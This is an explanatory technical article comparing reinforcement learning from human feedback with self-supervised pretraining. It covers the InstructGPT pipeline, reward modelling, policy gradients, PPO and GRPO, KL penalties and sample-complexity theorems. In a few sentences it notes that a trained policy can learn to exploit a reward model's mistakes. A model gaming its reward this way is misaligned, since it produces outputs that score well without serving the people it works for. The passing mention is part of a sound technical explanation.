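# Learning from Human Feedback Compared with Self-Supervised Training: Mathematics, Engineering and Cost

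## The two ways of training and what "complexity" means

A language model is a large neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train such models in two ways. In self-supervised training, the model learns to predict text that already exists, so the text itself supplies the right answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people say which of several answers they prefer, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have gone through both. RLHF needs more people and more kinds of components, and it is not obvious how much of that is unavoidable or when the result justifies it.

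### Predicting text

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model like this outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

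In the sentence "People went to the Moon and took pictures," the target after "People went to the" is "Moon", and the next target is "and". The text itself provides the targets, so a page of a thousand tokens yields close to a thousand training examples. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training, can therefore grow as far as text and computing power allow. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of two models and 33 trillion for the larger. People still do plenty of work choosing sources and filtering out junk, but they do not label the text token by token.

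A model that has only been pretrained (a "base model") continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2026), gives an example in which two models received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a convention on plant varieties, and 2009 being a common year. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

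### One prompt through the RLHF pipeline

The training method that became standard comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. They objected that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token of a webpage, which is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The table gives the inputs and outputs of each stage, with InstructGPT's numbers for everything after pretraining.

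| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing text, no labels | A base model that continues text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The base model; about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations by people | A model that answers prompts |
| Collection of comparisons | 33,000 prompts, with four to nine model responses to each | People's rankings of the responses |
| Reward modelling | The rankings; a copy of the fine-tuned model | A model that gives any response one number |
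| Reinforcement learning | The fine-tuned model; the reward model; 31,000 prompts without labels | The final model |

In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. Leike said GPT-3 might respond with theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how such a line would continue on a random webpage. The same request can illustrate the steps of the training pipeline.

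In supervised fine-tuning, a contractor writes a demonstration, here a good explanation for a child. The model then trains on it by next-token prediction, with the same loss (the measure of error that training reduces) as in pretraining. Only the data have changed, since someone wrote this text for the model to imitate. The resulting model answers the request. But it was trained only on answers to copy, with no examples of answers to avoid and no signal that one acceptable answer is better than another.

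The next stage supplies that signal. The fine-tuned model writes several explanations of the Moon landing. One may be accurate but full of orbital mechanics, another plain and short, and a third wrong. A labeller ranks them from best to worst, which requires recognising the best explanation but not being able to write it. Each pair in the ranking is one preference comparison, a judgement that response A is better than response B to the same prompt. Ranking four responses therefore gives six comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

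Nobody could read every response that a model produces during training, so a reward model scores them in place of the labeller. To build one, Ouyang and colleagues took a copy of a fine-tuned model, removed the final layer that produces token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. Training on the comparisons pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. The reward model can then score explanations of the Moon landing that no person has seen, though its scores are less reliable for explanations quite unlike those in the rankings.

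The next stage is reinforcement learning, which treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes a complete response to the prompt, called a rollout, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This stage uses no human answer to the prompt. Axios printed a one-sentence reply from the trained model: people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

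The score also includes a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, here the fine-tuned model from the first stage. Ziegler and colleagues explained that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy in the range of text where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. In their experiments on writing style, it also helped define the task, since labellers judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

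Developers often repeat the loop, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs. In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe reports that Meta did this in five rounds for Llama 2 and that Anthropic did it weekly.

### Reinforcement learning and human feedback are separate choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines two things that can each be used without the other. Human feedback is a source of judgements, and reinforcement learning is a way of training on judgements from any source. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own responses, receives scores for them, and shifts towards what scored well.

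In language work, reinforcement learning without human feedback is older than reinforcement learning with it. Ziegler and colleagues list several earlier systems that trained on formulas such as BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation. The modern counterpart is the verifiable reward, a score that a program computes, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, call training on such rewards the method of choice for eliciting reasoning. This training requires an outcome that a program can check, and no unit test exists for whether a six-year-old would follow an explanation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contrasts this limit with the wider range of tasks that preference-based reward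 models can cover.

AI feedback uses a language model instead of a human labeller. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) gives this judge model a conversation and two possible responses, and tells it to reply only with A or B. Plesner and colleagues study a newer form, in which the judge checks a response against a list of written criteria and the reward is a weighted sum of its verdicts.

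Human feedback without reinforcement learning is just as common. Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations is one example. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on human comparisons of outputs, without a separate reward model or rollouts.

Much confusion about cost comes from treating the two decisions as one. Training on human feedback means paying labellers, whether the method is DPO or PPO. The expense of generating rollouts and keeping several programs running in step comes from reinforcement learning, even when unit tests supply the reward and no labellers are involved. Lambert puts the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, at 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million spent pretraining its base model. That figure is very weak evidence of what human judgement costs in RLHF, because R1's large-scale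 reinforcement learning ran on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards, and preference reward models were used only in a final, mixed stage.

### From video games to verifiable rewards

Researchers had trained agents on people's ratings well before anyone tried it on large language models, but the amount of human attention required held the method back. Reinforcement learning systems can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged it prohibitively expensive to have a person reward all of that directly. They instead fitted a reward function to a small number of human comparisons and trained the agent against that function. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of Atari games or simulated robots and picked the better clip, giving feedback on less than 1% of the agent's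 interactions with its environment. According to DeepMind (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The tasks were modest: continuing a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and summarising articles and Reddit posts. Labellers chose the best of four outputs. The training already used most of the later recipe, including PPO, the KL penalty, and a reward model initialised from the language model's own weights. Further work on summaries followed in 2020.

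In January 2022, InstructGPT extended RLHF from single tasks to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface. When ChatGPT came out later that year, OpenAI said it had used the same methods, with slight differences in data collection. For a while, "RLHF" was nearly synonymous with everything that happens after pretraining. DPO followed in May 2023.

The turn to verifiable rewards began in late 2024. Lambert's group coined the phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for Tülu 3, where it described a small last stage that used roughly 10,000 prompts, after about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, as Lambert recounts. DeepSeek-R1 then made it the central part of training. By September 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) could describe an unremarkable training algorithm and credit essentially all of the gains to better synthetic data and practice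 environments, largely automatically generated tasks with their own reference solutions and reward signals. Current recipes still use human comparisons, but a much smaller share of the reinforcement learning depends on them.

### Four senses of complexity

Self-supervised training and RLHF are usually used in sequence, not as alternatives. DeepSeek-V4 was pretrained first. Separate copies of the model then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for mathematics, coding and other fields, and a last stage merged these specialists into one model. RLHF also depends on abilities gained in pretraining, because a reward model needs language ability to rank explanations and labellers need readable responses to compare. The two methods can also be combined in one stage. Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining updates into their reinforcement learning to recover performance that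 the model was losing on academic benchmarks.

A developer needs to know what learning from human feedback adds to a model that has already had self-supervised training, and how much more it costs. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put the added training at under 2% of the compute and data used for pretraining, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. That figure leaves out the contractors and the extra models, so four kinds of complexity need to be considered separately.

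Statistical complexity is the number of examples a method needs to reach a given quality. Theorists define this precisely as sample complexity, the number of data points needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. Using RLHF, Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons for good results on their style tasks, and used 60,000 for summaries. These numbers are tiny next to the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but the contrast is a little unfair to pretraining because the comparisons were enough only for a model that could already write.

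Computational complexity covers how many arithmetic operations a method performs and how much information about the task each one yields. Pretraining provides a target at every token. In the classic RLHF recipe, the policy must generate an entire response, token by token, before the reward model returns a single number for it.

Engineering complexity is the number of parts that must work together and how easily one can disrupt another. Pretraining at scale is hard engineering, but it trains one network on one fixed objective. Lambert describes RLHF as training several models in sequence and then linking them in a complex online optimisation. Some of this complexity is optional. Ziegler and colleagues found that collecting all the labels in advance was much simpler than gathering them while the policy trained. It worked equally well for style tasks, but on summaries of Reddit posts, labellers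 preferred the policy trained with ongoing collection 71% of the time.

Human complexity covers both the labour involved and the difficulty of the judgements. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds to compare two robot clips. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Those labellers still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Such disagreement also adds to the statistical complexity, because a reward model needs more labels when they are noisier.

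Developers can often reduce one kind of complexity by adding another. For example, Christiano and colleagues introduced the reward model to save human hours, but it added a second network to train and the risk that the agent would exploit that network's mistakes.

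## The two objectives and their gradients

Pretraining and RLHF both change a network's parameters by gradient descent. The training program works out how a small change in each parameter would affect some measure of error, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. In pretraining, the program can calculate that direction directly from a piece of text, but in the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, it can only estimate it from the policy's own outputs. Much of RLHF's algorithmic complexity comes from making that estimate less noisy.

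### Next-token prediction

For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the pretraining loss is the cross-entropy. It adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model, π, gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = − Σₜ log π(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token that the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. A token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, and the amount grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

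This loss can be derived from KL divergence, the quantity behind the KL penalty. For two distributions p and q, KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p, and it is zero only when the two are identical. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) starts from the KL divergence between the distribution of real text and the model's distribution, which equals the average cross-entropy loss minus the entropy of the text. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the loss brings the model's distribution as close as possible to that of the text.

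To get the gradient, start at the network's last layer, which outputs one number, a logit z, for every token v in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pᵥ = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

The loss at one position is therefore minus the true token's logit, plus log Σᵤ exp(zᵤ). Differentiating the first term gives −1 for the true token and 0 for all others. Differentiating the second gives pᵥ. As *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives, the gradient on the logits is

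∂loss/∂zᵥ = pᵥ − yᵥ

where yᵥ is 1 for the true token and 0 for the rest. Suppose that after "People went to the" a model gives "Moon" 0.2, "beach" 0.5 and all other tokens 0.3 together. If the text continues with "Moon", the gradient is −0.8 on "Moon", +0.5 on "beach" and +0.3 spread over the others. Descent moves against the gradient, so the logit for "Moon" rises and every other logit falls. One observed token has produced a correction for the entire vocabulary.

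*From Projection to Prediction* (2025) applies the same formula at every position of every text in a batch. Teacher forcing gives the model the true earlier tokens, even where its own predictions were wrong, so training can process all positions in parallel. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (2024) describes how this lets training optimise all the next-token predictions in a text jointly. The text stays the same as the model changes, so a program can prepare the data in advance and reuse it.

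### From comparisons to a reward

Reward modelling still looks much like this. Its usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the difference in reward determines how often people prefer one response to another:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeller's actual choice:

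loss = − log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The gradient of the reward model's loss with respect to the gap in scores is σ(gap) − 1, again the predicted probability minus the true value. If the two responses score equally, the gradient is −0.5 and training pushes their scores apart. The gradient is −0.12 if the chosen response already leads by 2, and −0.95 if it trails by 3. The comparisons are a fixed dataset with right answers, so fitting a reward model is ordinary supervised learning.

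Comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt. If the reward model adds 100 to its score for every response to one prompt, the gaps between the scores stay the same, and so do the predicted preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and notes that preference data cannot distinguish between equivalent functions. Suppose that two explanations of the Moon landing score 3 and 5, and two poems about rain score 8 and 10. The poems are not necessarily better, since labellers never compared a poem with an explanation. Comparisons do fix the scale of the scores, because doubling a gap from 1 to 2 changes the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. Developers usually set the level by convention, for example by shifting the scores to average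 zero.

### Learning from the policy's own responses

Once the reward model is ready, training holds it fixed and turns to the policy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, write the classic method as these two optimisations in sequence, with the following objective for the second:

J(π) = average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

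Here π₀ is the reference model and β sets the size of the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's responses, so a program can subtract β times this log ratio from each response's reward. At β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.11 for a response that is three times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Below, R(y) is the reward after this subtraction.

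J is hard to differentiate because it is an average over the policy's responses. A program could differentiate it directly if it could add up π(y | x) R(y) over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens, so the program has to sample a few. But the chain rule can't be applied through the sampling, because a small change in the parameters changes a token's probability smoothly, while the sampled token either stays the same or jumps to a different one. The reward model's score for a finished response therefore gives no derivative with respect to the policy's parameters.

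The score-function estimator, also known as the policy gradient, gets round this with one identity from calculus. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Since the derivative of log π is the derivative of π divided by π, it follows that ∇π = π ∇log π. Then

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x)

= Σ π(y | x) R(y) ∇log π(y | x)

= average of R(y) ∇log π(y | x) over the policy's responses

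R(y) also depends on the parameters through the KL penalty, but the extra term this creates averages to zero. A program can estimate the last line by sampling responses, scoring them, multiplying each score by the gradient of the response's log-probability, and taking the mean. This algorithm is called REINFORCE.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so ∇log π is the gradient supervised training would compute if that response were the text to imitate. REINFORCE therefore amounts to supervised training on the policy's own output, with each response weighted by its score. Conversely, *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) rewrites the pretraining gradient as a policy gradient with a built-in reward. This reward is 1/p for a true token of probability p, or 100 when p = 0.01, and zero for any other token.

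The two methods differ mainly in where their data come from. The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's responses. Each update changes the policy, so earlier responses come from an outdated version and the policy has to keep generating new ones.

The changing data also affect how developers can monitor training. Programs usually implement the policy gradient as a "loss", the negative of score times log-probability. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a teaching chapter on policy optimisation, warns that this is not a loss in the normal sense. Its gradient is correct at the current parameters, but its value does not measure performance. A program can keep lowering it on one batch while the policy gets much worse. A falling loss on unseen text is good evidence of progress in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning developers have to watch the average reward instead. In RLHF even the average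 reward can be unreliable, because it comes from a model that the policy can learn to exploit.

### When good responses are rare

An unbiased estimate of the gradient can still be very poor. Suppose, ignoring the KL penalty for now, that a prompt has one good response, which the policy produces with probability p = 0.01, and that a checker gives this response a reward of 1 and all others 0. The chance that a batch of 64 rollouts contains no success is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. In those batches every reward is zero, so the estimated gradient is zero and the computation used on the prompt is wasted. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 299 rollouts.

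Supervised training gets the full gradient ∇log p from one labelled example, a copy of the good response. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the two methods would differ even with unlimited sampling, because supervised training raises log p while standard reinforcement learning raises p. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the reinforcement learning gradient is 100 times smaller at p = 0.01, so progress is slowest on the prompts where the policy has most to learn.

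The REINFORCE estimate is also noisy. With 64 rollouts, the estimate measured along ∇log p has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.012, so the noise is larger than the signal. Reducing the noise to a tenth of the signal would take about 9,900 rollouts.

The example makes reinforcement learning look slightly worse than it is, because it leaves out the work of writing the labelled response. A learned reward model also gives graded scores, so it is rare for a whole batch to provide no signal. Still, the differences among 64 mediocre responses may provide little information about a good one that the policy has not yet produced.

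### Baselines, critics, clipping and groups

The simplest way to reduce the noise is to subtract a number, the baseline, from every reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged if the baseline b does not depend on the sampled response. The subtracted term then averages to b Σ π ∇log π = b Σ ∇π = b ∇(Σ π), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

Suppose three responses score 10, 11 and 12. Without a baseline, REINFORCE pushes up the probability of all three, with only slightly larger pushes for the better ones. Subtracting a baseline of 11 changes the weights to −1, 0 and +1, so the update favours the best response over the worst. A baseline is especially important in RLHF because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward. Scores of 110, 111 and 112 would fit the comparisons equally well, but without a baseline they would make the noise about ten times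 larger.

The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. In a variant called REINFORCE Leave One Out, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. If four responses earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the successful one has an advantage of 1 and the others −1/3. Lambert explains that leaving out a response's own reward keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. The drawback is that each prompt needs several responses.

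A more complex baseline uses a second network, the **value network** or critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished response. The training program fits the critic by squared error to the rewards that rollouts received, and keeps updating it as the policy changes. The critic makes it possible to assign credit within a response. Suppose an explanation of the Moon landing begins well and then says the astronauts went by aeroplane. A good critic's prediction drops at "aeroplane", so that token gets a negative advantage while the opening does not. A single baseline for the whole response would give every token the same weight. However, the developer has to train another large model, and its errors can distort the policy's updates. Lambert notes that there are no established best practices for learning a value function from a language model. InstructGPT initialised its critic from the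 reward model.

**PPO clipping.** Rollouts are expensive, so developers often take between one and four gradient steps on each batch, by Lambert's account. After the first step the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio ρ of its current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. That correction becomes unreliable as ρ moves away from 1, so PPO limits the incentive to move further. For a token with advantage A, it maximises

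min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had probability 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the gradient disappears once the probability passes 0.12. If the advantage is negative, it disappears below 0.08. Should the probability have moved the wrong way, the gradient stays in place and can correct it.

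Clipping and the KL penalty both constrain the policy, but relative to different models. Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy from the version that generated it, while the KL penalty grows with the policy's distance from a fixed reference model. A policy could stay within the clipping range at every step and still end up far from where it started.

Clipping makes updates more stable but adds a setting to tune and discards some information. Lambert notes that this is a problem for rare but important tokens, such as a key step in a line of reasoning. A token that starts at probability 0.001 reaches its limit at 0.0012 and then gets no more gradient from that batch. A later algorithm, CISPO, clips only the weight on each token's gradient, so every token still contributes.

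**Group-relative baselines.** Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, keeps PPO's clipping and drops the critic. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO doesn't need a critic, which saves memory and simplifies training, but it needs more rollouts per prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also changes how much weight each prompt gets. With one success among 64 responses, the success gets an advantage of 7.9. With 32 successes, each gets an advantage of 1. On average, the division multiplies the gradient for a prompt with success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.01 this factor is about 10, compared with 1 for plain reinforcement learning and 100 for supervised training. But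 the factor is also about 10 at p = 0.99, so GRPO gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always answers correctly. Lambert recounts a proposal to drop the division for this reason, though that would give less weight to hard prompts with a single success.

GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that this gives a biased gradient of the intended objective, whereas subtracting the log-probability ratio from the reward gives an unbiased one. Putting the plain log ratio in the loss is worse, because its gradient averages to zero, so the term has no effect as a penalty. Many recent training recipes for reasoning avoid the problem by leaving out the KL penalty.

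None of these methods helps when all the responses in a group fail, because every reward then equals the group mean. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing the summed gradients by the number of successes instead of the number of rollouts. As the number of rollouts increases, the expected update approaches the supervised gradient ∇log p, whereas REINFORCE would only estimate ∇p more precisely. On mathematical reasoning, models trained this way matched the performance of GRPO-trained models with up to 20 times less sampling at test time. A batch with no successes still contributes nothing to the update. *SERA* (2026) addresses this by giving prompts with low success rates more of a fixed rollout budget, which makes groups with no successes less common but doesn't eliminate them.

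### The policy that training aims for

Although the policy gradient is hard to estimate, the policy that maximises J has an exact formula. Define

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where the normaliser Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(q/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

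J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ q)

for each prompt. The policy cannot affect Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals q.

Take three possible responses and β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

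The fourth column adds up to Z = 1.98, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. The probability of the best response, C, rises from 0.10 to 0.37, but the worst response keeps more than a third of the probability because it was so likely under the reference model. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.02 and a KL penalty of 0.34, for a total of 0.68. Halving β to 0.5 changes the optimal probabilities to 0.09, 0.19 and 0.71. No value of β can give a positive probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

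With three responses, calculating Z takes a minute on a calculator. With text, Z is a sum over every possible response, and the reward model must score each one. Sampling from the reference model can give an estimate of Z, but a few rare responses may dominate the sum. At β = 0.1, a response that scores 2 points higher than another counts about 485 million times as much. Rafailov and colleagues note that estimating Z still takes a lot of computation even once the reward model is available. Reinforcement learning avoids the calculation by gradually adjusting a network towards q, while DPO avoids it by comparing two responses to the same prompt, which cancels Z.

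Z also cancels any constant added to the reward. If the rewards in the table were 100, 101 and 102, each entry in the fourth column would be exp(100) times larger, and so would Z, so the optimal probabilities would not change. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general result that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal policy. The missing constant therefore doesn't affect which policy is optimal, though it can add a lot of noise during training.

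The formula for J also makes the two objectives comparable. Pretraining minimises KL(data ‖ π), an average over existing text, while RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ q), an average over the policy's own responses. Suppose the target splits its probability evenly between two good responses, but the model always produces the same one. The pretraining divergence would be infinite, because the model gives the other response probability zero. The RLHF divergence would be only 0.69. Lambert describes supervised training as tending to cover all the modes, or peaks, of the target, and reinforcement learning as tending to seek out one of them.

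## How many comparisons are needed in theory

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 55% of the time. A developer needs about 780 comparisons to distinguish this from an even split, with a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 55% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2. Detecting a gap half that size takes four times as many comparisons, roughly 3,100, because the random error in a measured win rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The sample complexity is therefore of order 1/ε², where ε is the accuracy required.

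Collecting 780 judgements for every pair of responses would be too expensive. A reward model has to infer from some comparisons how people would judge other responses, and training then has to use that model to produce a good policy. Theorems about how many comparisons this takes mostly give worst-case bounds with unspecified constants, so they are more useful for identifying what increases the number than for predicting it.

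### Close and lopsided comparisons

When the gap is large, the difficulty is instead estimating its size. A wins 99.75% of the time if it is 6 points better than C, and 99.33% of the time if it is 5 points better. One or two comparisons show which is better but provide very little information about how much better. Fisher information measures how much one more observation adds to the precision of an estimate. For a reward gap, it equals σ(1 − σ), the chance of winning times the chance of losing.

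| Reward gap | Win rate | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 240 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 1,400 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 550,000 |

At large gaps, each extra point of reward multiplies the number of comparisons by about 2.7.

This matters when a developer judges two good responses by comparing each with a poor one. Suppose A beats C by 6 points and B beats C by 5. By the same standard as in the opening example, about 35 direct comparisons of A with B are enough to detect the difference between them. Comparing each of them with C instead takes about 4,000 judgements per response, or 8,000 in total.

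### An accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied a simplified reward model in which the true reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features of each response, such as the outputs of a pretrained model's last hidden layer. They estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the usual Bradley-Terry loss. They prove that with n comparisons, the typical error in the predicted reward gap between two responses, over the pairs that people compared, is at most of order √(d/n)/γ, where γ is the lowest information per comparison that the range of possible rewards allows.

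In the best case, where all the gaps are close to zero, standard theory requires about 100 comparisons per feature for a typical error of 0.2. Many models with around eight billion parameters have 4,096 features in their last hidden layer, so they would need about 410,000 comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues got good results on style tasks from 5,000 comparisons, so either the rewards depended on far fewer features or much cruder estimates were good enough.

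The guarantee covers only pairs of responses like those in the data, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward may choose other responses. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses and two traits that affect the true reward. The first trait lowers it by 1 point and the second raises it by 0.1.

| Response | Traits | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | −0.9 | with B, many times |
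| B | first only | −1.0 | with A many times, with C once |
| C | neither | 0 | with B, once |
| D | second only | 0.1 | none |

D is the best response. B has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison with C. If it does, the fitted reward model treats the first trait as an advantage, and the policy chooses A or B, which is at least 1 point worse than D. More comparisons of A with B do not prevent this, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 however many are added.

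Zhu and colleagues analyse a remedy called pessimism. The algorithm collects all the reward functions plausible given the data, rather than relying on the best-fitting one. It rates each policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it, and picks the policy with the highest rating. In the example, the estimate for the first trait comes from one comparison, so A and B get low ratings. A and B differ only in the second trait, so the data determine its value well. With enough data, the algorithm chooses D, which nobody compared with anything, and the loss shrinks as 1/√n.

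Pessimism succeeds here because the data have good coverage, which means they contain information about the features of the best response even though they don't include the response itself. If the data contained nothing about the second trait, no algorithm could determine that D was better than C.

Exact pessimism is impractical for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT's KL penalty has a similar effect because it keeps the policy within the range that the data cover. Their proof doesn't fully extend to large neural networks, where training also changes the features. For nonlinear reward functions, their error bound includes a term that does not vanish as the number of comparisons grows.

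### Asking people only when the reward is uncertain

Comparisons contain less information than rewards, since anyone who knows the rewards can work out the preferences. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, asked whether this makes learning fundamentally harder. They answer that in most cases it does not, and they prove it by building an interface through which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can run on comparisons. The interface starts with a set of candidate reward functions and one fixed rollout, generated at random, to serve as a yardstick. It then works as follows:

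1. The learning algorithm produces a rollout and requests its reward.
2. The interface checks whether the remaining candidates roughly agree on the gap between this rollout and the yardstick. If they do, it returns that gap as the reward and asks nobody.
3. If they disagree, people compare the rollout with the yardstick several times. The interface converts the win rate into a reward gap and returns it.
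4. The interface discards the candidates that fit the answers badly.

The main theorem guarantees a nearly optimal policy from exactly as many rollouts as the algorithm would need with true rewards. The number of human judgements is at most of order

d² / (α² g²)

up to logarithmic factors. Here g is the error in the rewards that the learning algorithm can tolerate. The number d is the eluder dimension of the set of candidate reward functions, which is roughly the number of times that a new rollout can take the learner by surprise. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, it grows about in proportion to the number of features. The constant α is the smallest slope of the link function, the function that turns a reward gap into a win rate.

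This is a strong result about rollouts, but the algorithm may still need more human judgements than rollouts. Wang and colleagues give upper bounds on both numbers for small environments, where the algorithm can list every state and action. The bound on judgements is SA/(Hα²) times the bound on rollouts, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of a rollout. With 100 state-action pairs and rollouts of 10 steps, that factor is at least 160, since α can't exceed 0.25 for the logistic function. Because both are upper bounds, the true ratio could be smaller.

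Rankings reduce the number of requests to labellers, but by less than they seem to. InstructGPT's labellers produced 36 pairs by ranking nine responses. Wang and colleagues explain that, under the standard model of rankings, outcomes are independent for pairs that share no response, and nine responses can form at most four such pairs at a time. The remaining pairs add information but overlap heavily. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT did, still leads to the right reward in their linear setting, but fitting each ranking as a whole uses a large dataset more efficiently.

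The theorem also requires a link function that is known and never flat. Wang and colleagues show with two examples that learning can be impossible otherwise. In the first, a good outcome beats a middling one 70% of the time, the middling one beats a bad one 80% of the time, and the good one beats the bad one 90.3% of the time. The logistic function fits these figures with rewards of 0.85 for the good outcome, 0 for the middling one and −1.39 for the bad one, but a different link function fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3.

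Now suppose the policy must choose between a guaranteed middling outcome and a gamble with a 61% chance of the good outcome and a 39% chance of the bad one. (The paper mistakenly swaps these two probabilities.) The gamble is worth −0.02 under the first set of rewards and +0.005 under the second. Comparisons between the outcomes can't show which choice is right, however many are collected.

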